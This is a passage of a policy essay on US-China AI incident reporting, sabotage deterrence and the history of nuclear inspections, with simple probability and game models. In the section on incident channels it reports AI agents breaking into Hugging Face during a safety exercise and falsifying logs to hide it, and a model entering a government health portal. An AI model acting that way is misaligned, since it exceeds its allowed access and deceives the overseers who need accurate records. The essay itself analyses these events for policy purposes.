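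The hardest part may be protecting sensitive information. A useful warning would include details of how the agent got in and how to stop it, but those details might also reveal an unrepaired flaw in widely used software or something about a secret model's capabilities. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that leave such details out. Triolo thinks that a channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected what they shared.

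A receiving government must also decide whether to believe the warning. Let $a$ be its estimate, before it hears anything, of the chance that an incident was a deliberate attack. Let $h$ be the chance that the other government sends a warning after a genuine accident, and $d$ the chance that it sends a false one to disguise an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

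$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{ad}{ad + (1-a)h}, \qquad P(\text{attack} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{a(1-d)}{a(1-d) + (1-a)(1-h)}.$$

Suppose the victim thinks attack and accident equally likely, and that its rival reports 90% of accidents but would also falsely report 30% of attacks as accidents. A warning then lowers the victim's estimate that the incident was an attack from 50% to 25%, which might be enough to prevent retaliation. Silence raises it to about 88%. If the rival reports only 40% of accidents, because its companies miss the rest or keep quiet about them, a warning lowers the estimate only to 43% and silence raises it only to 54%. The channel would then be of little use, which is why Triolo's domestic reporting rules matter more than the channel itself.

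The danger is that a government will expect prompt warnings from a rival that can't yet give them. In July 2026 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have stayed silent for a week because it knew nothing, and Beijing might have taken the silence as an admission of guilt. Christopher LaRoche has a similar worry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack.

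A sabotage-deterrence regime would make the channel more useful, because states that expected sabotage would have more need to identify accidents. It would also make the channel less trustworthy, because a state that had just disabled a rival's data centre with an AI agent could use it to claim the attack was an accident. In the model, this opportunity for deception raises $d$. If false warnings became as likely as honest ones, the messages would carry no information.

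### Pressures in both directions

The Hugging Face attack did much to make accidents a diplomatic subject. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and that they falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June, during internal training and evaluation. The company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

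Both incidents undermine Bessent's claims to CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. American models carried out both attacks while their developer was training or testing them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them for defence, so it fought the attack with an open Chinese model. Staying ahead may protect the United States from Chinese hackers, but it doesn't protect anyone from accidents at the companies that are ahead.

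People in the industry have asked for more than a hotline. Employees of AI laboratories have circulated a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that no country could manage AI alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Altman added that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. KJZZ reports that a growing number of technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres.

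The competition has become harsher. On 16 November the American Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

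China is also building its own coalition. Roytburg reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Governments that see chip controls as a way to keep them behind will probably suspect that other American safety proposals have the same purpose.

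Supporters of the narrow view could reply that rivals are supposed to compete and cooperate at the same time. Washington tightened the chip rules on the same day that Xi welcomed Trump and promised more cooperation on AI. That is some evidence that the two can coexist, but it was an easy test because Xi gave up nothing by making the promise. A working channel for reporting accidents would be a harder test, because Chinese officials would have to disclose an embarrassing accident to a government that was trying to hold back their industry and might use the report to justify more restrictions.

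### How much more is possible

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship between the United States and China could bear at present. He thought that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, so the United States wouldn't readily give up its advantage and China wouldn't accept rules that preserved the gap. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

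Some Chinese scholars are equally cautious. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year between the two presidents, but warned against "excessive illusions" that it would change American policy. Nothing since September refutes McGuire. Trump's "joint guardrails" are more ambitious than the September texts but, unlike them, have not been written down.

The more hopeful specialists see small steps as groundwork for larger ones. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could lead to later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content for now if each side explained how it sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Such talks might give officials a shared vocabulary and contacts on the other side, but they might also let both governments claim progress while the race continued.

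Amodei put the steps in a different order at the Security Council. He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and only then add a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, which is easier because it needs no verification, but therefore gives them no practice at it.

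Agreeing only on shared dangers also does nothing to restrain the race itself. An incident channel starts working after something has gone wrong, so it helps with recoverable accidents. Scher and colleagues fear a misaligned superintelligence, where recovery from the first serious accident might be impossible. A government that shares this fear has to prevent the accident, but competition may tempt both laboratories and their governments to accept more risk.

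EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, an item on the American side's expected agenda for November that went further than warnings. China's public summary didn't mention the idea. Each government would want assurance that the other's laboratories had run the tests and acted on the results, and a promise to report accidents would not provide it.

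## Have rivals moved from threats to inspections before?

Each of the four views includes a prediction about how rivals come to accept checks on themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them, while Scher and colleagues expect fear of AI itself to do so. The more hopeful supporters of a narrow agreement think small steps will lead to bigger ones. Nobody can test these predictions on AI yet, but nuclear history offers comparable cases. Iran's enemies sabotaged its nuclear programme for years before it accepted strict limits. The United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war in 1962 and were inspecting each other's missile bases by 1988. Argentina and Brazil opened their secret nuclear plants to each other without any threats.

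### Iran before the deal

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The dispute with Iran is mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at high speed. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs use about 90%.

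An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The next year, soon after American troops took Baghdad, Iran suspended enrichment and gave wider access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had also stopped designing a weapon. The episode is probably the best evidence from Iran that fear of attack can lead a country to accept inspections. But Britain, France and Germany, which negotiated the suspension, wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently, and Iran resumed it in 2006.

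Stuxnet followed, and later reporting traced it to the United States and Israel. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the IAEA's quarterly reports to estimate the damage. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and Iran removed about 1,000 of them over the next few months. The worm's code would speed the machines up towards 1,410 rotations a second for 15 minutes, about as fast as their aluminium tubes could bear. It would wait 27 days, slow them drastically for 50 minutes, and later repeat the cycle, with the alarms switched off during the attacks. The three researchers called their assessment preliminary because they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the equipment the worm targeted.

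Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in a year, or about 870 of 8,692 machines. So the thousand centrifuges that the worm may have broken in a few months were close to the number that would fail in a bad year. Iran replaced the broken machines quickly, and its output of enriched uranium rose, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. By November 2010 about 4,800 were running, up from just under 4,000 a year earlier, according to Oneindia's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 Iranian nuke fuel centrifuges a year ago* (2011). Albright and colleagues later judged that Stuxnet had slowed the programme without stopping Iran from stockpiling uranium, as Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports.

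Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers also killed four Iranian nuclear scientists with bombs and guns. Iran blamed Israel. A fifth scientist survived an attack, and Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy organisation.

By November 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, more than twice as many as before Stuxnet, and was running about 10,000 of them. Some were at Fordow, a second plant, built inside a mountain. Iran had begun building there before Stuxnet, presumably because it feared air strikes. So it responded to threats partly by hardening its facilities, as MAIM's critics would expect.

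### What produced the 2015 agreement

American officials began meeting Iranians secretly in Oman in July 2012. By the following spring they had hinted that the United States might accept some uranium enrichment by Iran, which it had always refused. In June 2013 Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election after promising relief from sanctions. An interim deal followed in November. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted or converted its 20% uranium, added no centrifuges and gave inspectors daily access to both enrichment plants. It received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion over six months.

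The full agreement, signed in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, was built around breakout time. For Iran this meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb:

$$t_{\text{breakout}} = \frac{W}{N s}$$

Here $W$ is the enrichment work still to do, measured in separative work units, $N$ is the number of centrifuges, and $s$ is the work each one does in a year. A bomb takes roughly 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, and Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.9 a year. In 2013 Iran already had tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which left only about 1,500 units to do. With 10,000 machines running, that would have taken two months. The agreement cut the working machines to 5,060 and the stock to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That left about 4,400 units to do, so breakout would have taken about a year. These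 are textbook approximations, but they match the American government's claims at the time.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA could monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. Disputes over access to suspicious undeclared sites had to be settled within 24 days. To enforce the deal, negotiators invented "snapback", which would restore UN sanctions 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, either leading power can block a punishment.

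It is hard to credit sabotage with this agreement. Iran's programme grew throughout the campaign, and three years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the interim deal. Sabotage could plausibly have given sanctions more time to work and helped persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, but neither effect would show that sabotage made Iran want inspectors.

Sanctions fit the timing better. The Security Council had imposed some since 2006 while Iran kept adding centrifuges, but the severe ones came in 2012, when Europe stopped buying Iranian oil and Washington pressed other customers to buy less. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half and its currency collapsed, which gave it a strong reason to bargain. But the European talks of 2003 to 2005 had failed over the demand for no enrichment at all, and Iran seems unlikely to have signed in 2015 if Washington had insisted on the same demand. Probably,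 sanctions led Iran to negotiate and the American concession on enrichment made a deal acceptable.

Iran's case supports one part of the deterrence view. Hendrycks and his co-authors want a narrow ban that leaves states with plenty of permitted AI, and Iran accepted limits only once it could keep a permitted programme. The rest of the Iranian case applies less well to AI. No coalition could cut off American trade as the West cut off Iranian oil. American chip controls put pressure on China, but so far they haven't led China to offer to admit inspectors.

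The 2015 agreement with Iran also widened an inspection system that already existed, whereas AI has none. Iran had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, and IAEA staff had been counting the centrifuges at Natanz since 2003. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium, but the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. If it falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a state twelve months from a forbidden capability would be four months away a year later, without cheating or buying more chips.

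### How Iran's inspectors lost access

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran waited a year before exceeding the agreement's limits.

Sabotage then resumed, and Iran responded each time by enriching uranium further or limiting inspections. After assassins killed Iran's leading weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020, the Iranian parliament passed a law that raised enrichment to 20% and ended the wider inspections. Two days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop that June, Iran stopped the IAEA from replacing its cameras there for months, claiming that the saboteurs might have used them. Iran may have been looking for excuses, and the American withdrawal had already begun to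 weaken the nuclear deal. Still, these attacks did not provide the "scaffolding" for an agreement that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

Enriching uranium to 60% left Iran what The Washington Times (2026) calls a short technical step from weapons grade. Turning 60% uranium into one bomb's worth at 90% takes only about 60 of the original 5,400 units of work. A few hundred centrifuges could do it in a few months, and Iran had thousands, many of them faster than the basic type.

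The United States and Iran began new talks on 12 April 2025, with Oman mediating, according to The Iran Primer. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants. In September, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo, according to *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material* (Ahmadova, 2025). But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which returned that month. By March 2026, Iran was still letting inspectors into undamaged sites but had let nobody into the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2026).

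The next round of diplomacy came early in 2026, when Trump moved forces to the Gulf and suggested that he might order a limited strike to make Tehran negotiate. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport (*Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, 2026) that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, later enrich only as much as its reactors needed, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. The Omani mediator spoke of "substantial progress", but American officials said that Iran wasn't serious, had turned down free nuclear fuel and wouldn't discuss its missiles. On 28 February, two days after the third round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader.

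If the account of the offer is right, the threat got Iran to propose limits and monitoring, but the attack came anyway. A threat gives a state a reason to accept inspectors only if the state believes that accepting them will prevent an attack, and after being attacked twice during negotiations, Iran has little reason to believe that. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for negotiated limits, partly blames the lead American negotiator, Steve Witkoff. It argues in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* that he knew too little about Iran's programme and misdescribed its positions, which probably fed Trump's impatience. Talks on AI would depend even more on technical details that few diplomats understand.

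A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026) prints the text. Both sides renounced the threat of force, and the United States promised to end sanctions and arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction. Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. It would also leave its nuclear programme unchanged until a final deal, though nobody outside Iran knew the programme's exact state. The nuclear talks would begin only once the United States had started lifting its naval blockade and releasing frozen money.

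The truce then broke down, and each side blamed the other. Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US as Hormuz dispute* reports that Iran has sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but won't discuss it until Washington meets its other conditions, while Washington wants to discuss the nuclear programme in the first round. Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) reports that on 1 December a Qatari official still hoped to revive the talks after a months-long impasse.

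In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA that they couldn't return while the United States threatened its nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the agency probably wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. This may be an excuse, but an honest inspection report can show an attacker how much damage it did. Albright and his colleagues used the IAEA's own centrifuge counts to estimate what Stuxnet had destroyed, and a government planning another attack could have done the same.

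The bombing has left outsiders knowing less about Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Since June 2025, no inspector has verified the country's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Satellites can watch the damaged sites, and Grossi said in October that the agency had seen no sign of Iran repairing them. But JNS reports that the agency doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. A copy of an AI model would be much easier to hide than Iran's uranium.

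Pressure in Iran for a bomb has grown too. On 12 November the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian report. The Arms Control Association judged in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that the strikes had set the programme back but couldn't remove Iran's ability to build a weapon. That seems right, and the strikes have probably strengthened Iran's desire for one.

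### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had built near Baghdad, before it started operating. For years many people treated the raid as proof that a single strike can end a nuclear programme.

Research on the Iraqi side has made this hard to believe. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that before the raid Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started one in secret. Dan Reiter cites estimates that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also turned from a large reactor, which inspectors visited and aircraft could hit, to enriching uranium in workshops that were easier to hide. The IAEA kept inspecting Iraq's declared sites through the 1980s but missed the secret ones.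 It learned how much it had missed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In the raid's defence, Iraq never got a bomb, and without the raid Saddam might have built one from Osirak's plutonium. Many specialists doubt this, because the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose and French technicians would have been there to notice an attempt. Nobody can know what would have happened. But Iraq's shift from one visible site to many hidden ones is well documented. AI developers could make the same shift more easily, because they can divide their chips among ordinary data centres. An attack on the largest data centre might therefore make inspectors' job harder.

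### The theory of gradual reassurance

If attacks tend to drive programmes into hiding, perhaps rivals could try reassuring each other instead. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a small, friendly step, carry it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invite the rival to reciprocate. It picks steps that the rival can check and that leave its own deterrent intact. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side pushes back in proportion and later tries again.

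Osgood thought that mistrust was largely psychological and that enough friendly acts would wear it away. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd instead treats mistrust as a reasonable response to not knowing what the rival wants. A friendly act is informative only if a hostile state would have been unlikely to do it, which generally means that the act must involve some sacrifice or risk.

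Some numbers make the difference clearer. *Against racing to AGI* lays out the strategic situation as supporters of an AI race see it. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with nothing. With those payoffs a state does best to race whatever its rival does, and no amount of reassurance will help. (The paper's authors reject this picture.) But suppose a state has no wish to dominate anyone, so that racing is worth only 2 to it in either case. If $p$ is the chance that its rival will hold back too, it should hold back when

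$$3p > 2, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Suppose a state starts with a probability $p$ of 50% that its rival is sincere. The rival makes an easy gesture, such as opening a hotline, which 90% of sincere states would make but so would 60% of states that secretly intend to race. By Bayes' rule, $p$ rises to 60%, which isn't enough. A more demanding gesture that 90% of sincere states but only 20% of the racers would make would instead raise $p$ to 82%, which is enough. Repeating the easy gesture may add very little, because a state that was willing to fake it once will probably fake it again.

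A gesture can also be too risky. Sincere states won't make one that would ruin them if their rival turned out to be hostile. The useful steps lie somewhere in between. For AI, letting a rival's inspectors into one large data centre might be such a step, while leaving every laboratory open to the rival's spies, as Hendrycks suggests, might be too risky.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

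The Cuban crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet press printed his speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. By August they had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described these months, plausibly, as a real-life trial of Osgood's method.

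But the treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Washington wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Khrushchev offered two or three, and his generals regarded even those as licensed spying. So the two sides banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. Within 15 months, Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev had lost power, and the Soviet Union was building missiles faster than ever.

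The next large step, in 1972, also did without inspectors. The two governments capped their long-range missile launchers and sharply limited defences against missiles. Satellites could count the silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other monitoring systems (its "national technical means") or deliberately hide what it had agreed to limit. MIRI's draft copies this promise. The negotiators limited silos partly because silos were easy to see, but the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. An AI agreement that counted only data centres would similarly leave countries free to improve their algorithms.

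Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very poor by 1983. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe that November, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In September 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed that any of them could inspect another's large military exercises on 36 hours' notice. A state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987. That December, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which required both countries to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors began visiting missile bases in July 1988, and each country could station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

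Just over 24 years passed between the hotline agreement and the first American inspection of a Soviet exercise. Gorbachev accepted such inspections after only 18 months in office. His country was stagnating under the cost of its army, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had shown him the harm secrecy could do. Unlike his predecessors, he also believed that the Soviet Union could be safe with fewer weapons.

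Gorbachev's behaviour fits Kydd's theory well. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 1988 he announced that he would cut his army by half a million men, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do. Western governments had heard friendly Soviet speeches for decades, but these acts convinced many of them that he was sincere.

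The earlier steps helped once a willing leader took power. The Stockholm rules built on voluntary notices of military exercises that European states had been sending since 1975, and by the 1980s both sides employed people who had spent their careers negotiating verification. But two decades of hotlines and treaties didn't bring such a leader to power or prevent the crisis of 1983.

Supporters of deterrence can fairly point to NATO's missiles, which gave Moscow more reason to give up its own. The West had offered since 1981 to cancel the deployment if Moscow did so, and the combination of pressure and an offer may well have shaped the deal. But the same missiles and offer had led only to a walkout under earlier Soviet leaders, who distrusted inspections.

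The Americans also had second thoughts about inspections. For years Washington had demanded them anywhere and at any time, confident that Moscow would refuse. When Gorbachev seemed ready to agree in 1987, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers realised that Soviet officers might soon be inspecting their buildings, and Washington asked for less intrusive inspections. American AI companies could easily realise late in a negotiation that they have the same objection.

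### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil provide the best evidence for gradual steps. In the 1970s both had military governments, worked on nuclear technology that could lead to a bomb, and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980.

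In 1983 Argentina told Brazil that it had built a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, shortly before announcing it publicly. Civilians replaced military rulers in Argentina that December and in Brazil in March 1985. In July 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed President José Sarney of Brazil around Pilcaniyeu. Sarney wrote to Alfonsín before revealing Brazil's own uranium enrichment that September, and in April 1988 he invited Alfonsín to the opening of a Brazilian plant at Iperó. Specialists from both countries also visited and asked detailed questions.

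In July 1991 the two governments created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. An agreement that December brought in the IAEA, so that other countries wouldn't have to rely on the two neighbours' assurances. ABACC began work in 1992, twelve years after the first nuclear agreement but only five after Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu.

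This sequence comes very close to what Osgood described. The visits also pass Kydd's test, because a president who shows a rival his most secret plant gives up real secrecy, and a government secretly racing for a bomb would probably not have done that.

The rivalry was mild, however. The two countries hadn't fought each other since the 19th century, neither had nuclear weapons, and neither had threatened to attack the other's plants. They were also planning a common market. The new presidents had a domestic motive too. Their armed forces ran parts of the nuclear programmes, and opening the programmes to foreigners was one way for civilians to find out what the officers were doing and control it.

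That motive might apply to AI better than the friendship does. The US and Chinese governments both depend on companies whose most advanced work they may not fully understand, and either could learn as much about its own laboratories from a joint inspection as about its rival's. But opening a laboratory that expects to give its country a decisive advantage is a much larger concession than opening a small enrichment plant in Patagonia.

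### The attempts that led nowhere

The cases of Iran, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Argentina and Brazil are famous partly because they led to inspections. People who study how rivals come to trust each other tend to pick cases in which they did, and few historians study early steps, such as a hotline, that led to nothing. This makes early steps look more promising than they were.

In January 1992, six months after Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement that created ABACC, the two Koreas signed a joint declaration that banned nuclear weapons and enrichment and provided for inspections of each other's sites. A joint commission met repeatedly that year but never agreed on which sites to inspect or how. No South Korean inspector ever visited a Northern nuclear plant, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The Koreas had promised at least as much as Argentina and Brazil, but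 they did not both want to end their rivalry, and the North was less willing to be inspected.

India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after fighting in 1999 and 2025. Yet nearly 38 years after the agreement, neither country inspects the other's nuclear sites. Confidence-building measures can last for decades without leading to inspections, and the AI incident channel that the United States and China promised in September 2026 could turn out the same way.

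Leaving cases out can also make threats look less effective than they were. Libya offered to discuss its nuclear programme in March 2003, as American forces were about to invade Iraq, and by December it had agreed to give the programme up and let inspectors in. Muammar Gaddafi also wanted relief from sanctions and had sought international acceptance for years, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of the offers. Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but it let the IAEA visit the site only once.

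The table shows the time from the first agreed step or secret talks to the first inspections at sensitive sites. For Iran, where inspectors were already present, the end date is when they gained daily access.

| Rivals | First step | Inspections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya with the United States and Britain | 2003 | 2003 | under 1 year |
| Iran and the United States | 2012 | 2014 | 18 months |
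| Argentina and Brazil | 1980 | 1992 | 12 years |
| Soviet Union and United States | 1963 | 1987 | 24 years |
| North and South Korea | 1992 | none | 34 years so far |
| India and Pakistan | 1988 | none | nearly 38 years so far |

Six cases are too few to estimate how long the move to inspections takes, and different starting dates would change the numbers. But in the two quick cases, a weak state gave way to a much stronger one. Pairs that were closer to equal took twelve years or more, or never moved to inspections. The United States and China are closer to equal than the United States and Libya were. If Wang is right that AI systems will soon automate AI research, the two countries have less than twelve years to make that move.

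Even in the slow cases, most of the delay came before leaders wanted inspections. Gorbachev took 18 months, and Argentina and Brazil went from their first presidential visit to a joint inspectorate in four years. Once leaders wanted inspections, it helped greatly if someone had already worked out how to carry them out. The IAEA has existed since 1957, so Libya and Iran could admit trained inspectors within weeks of deciding to. AI has no comparable body, so if an American president and a Chinese leader made the same decision tomorrow, they would have no trained inspectors to send.

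## Can a state bind itself when it is about to gain the upper hand?

A leader who sincerely wants an agreement must still convince the rival that his country will keep the agreement once the country is stronger. This can be impossible even when the two governments understand each other perfectly. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both should usually prefer some division to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments may fail to agree on one. They may hide or lie about what they know to get better terms. Or, even if they have no secrets, one may later gain by breaking the deal, with nobody to stop it. This second reason is called the commitment problem.

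### Why rivals doubt a rising state's promise

In Fearon's model, State A is getting stronger and State B is not. In each period A demands a share of whatever they are disputing. B either accepts or goes to war, and the winner of a war gets its way for good. A would win with probability $p_1$ today and with a higher probability, $p_2$, from the next period onwards. A war costs B an amount $c_B$, and both states value next period's gains at a fraction $\delta$ of today's. B does better to attack at once when

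$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

A can't concede enough to keep B from acting against it. The most it can do today is let B have everything in dispute for one period, after which A will be strong enough to demand most of it back. A could promise to demand less later, but nobody could enforce that promise.

As an invented example, suppose the states are evenly matched today, $\delta$ is 0.9, and a war would cost B twice what the whole prize is worth in one period. The right-hand side is then 0.02. If A's chance of winning will rise to 55%, the left-hand side is just below zero and B waits. If it will rise to 60%, the left-hand side is 0.04 and B attacks. Sole control of a superintelligence might shift the odds by much more than ten points. A nuclear war would cost B much more, which is a reason to hold back, but covert sabotage would cost it little.

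B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade. German leaders had this fear about Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Powell (2006) found that several kinds of commitment problem Fearon had treated separately share the same basic mechanism: a shift in power too large and too fast for the rising state to compensate its rival in the meantime.

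A race to superintelligence could produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a more than 50% chance that a state which builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Countries usually keep treaties partly because others would punish a breach, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the punishment. Its rivals might be glad to see it build superintelligence if they could be sure it would share the wealth. *Against racing to AGI* also expects preventive war to be more plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise in advance not to dominate others.

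The theory doesn't imply that an attack is inevitable. Fearon thought preventive motives probably combined with other causes to make war more likely in 1914, and did not produce it alone. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but eventually let China build the bomb. With AI, the preventive motive would most likely combine with the dispute over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there leads to war.

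### How good detection has to be

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what an agreement would need to survive this temptation. Two states have 100 units to divide. If they sabotage each other's projects, each gets 40 and 20 are wasted. If both keep the agreement, each gets 50. If one cheats and wins the race, it gets 95 and the other gets 5.

Let $q$ be the chance that the rival catches a cheat in time and sabotages its project, which leaves the cheat with 40. Compliance pays when

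$$50 \ge 40q + 95(1-q) = 95 - 55q, \quad\text{that is, when } q \ge \tfrac{45}{55} \approx 82\%.$$

Both states prefer the deal to mutual sabotage, but either will break it if it expects a one-in-five chance of getting away with cheating. Better inspections could solve this if inspectors can catch cheating more than four times in five.

Now suppose the cheat has hardened its facilities, so that sabotage succeeds only half the time. Even after being caught, it can expect

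$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 95 = 67.5,$$

which is more than the 50 it would get by complying. It will therefore cheat even if detection is certain. Inspectors could report every violation on the day it happened and the deal would still fail.

More generally, if sabotage works with probability $r$, compliance requires $q \times r$ to be at least 82%.

| Chance that sabotage works | Detection rate needed |
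|---|---|
| 100% | 82% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 82% | 100% |
| 50% | no rate is high enough |

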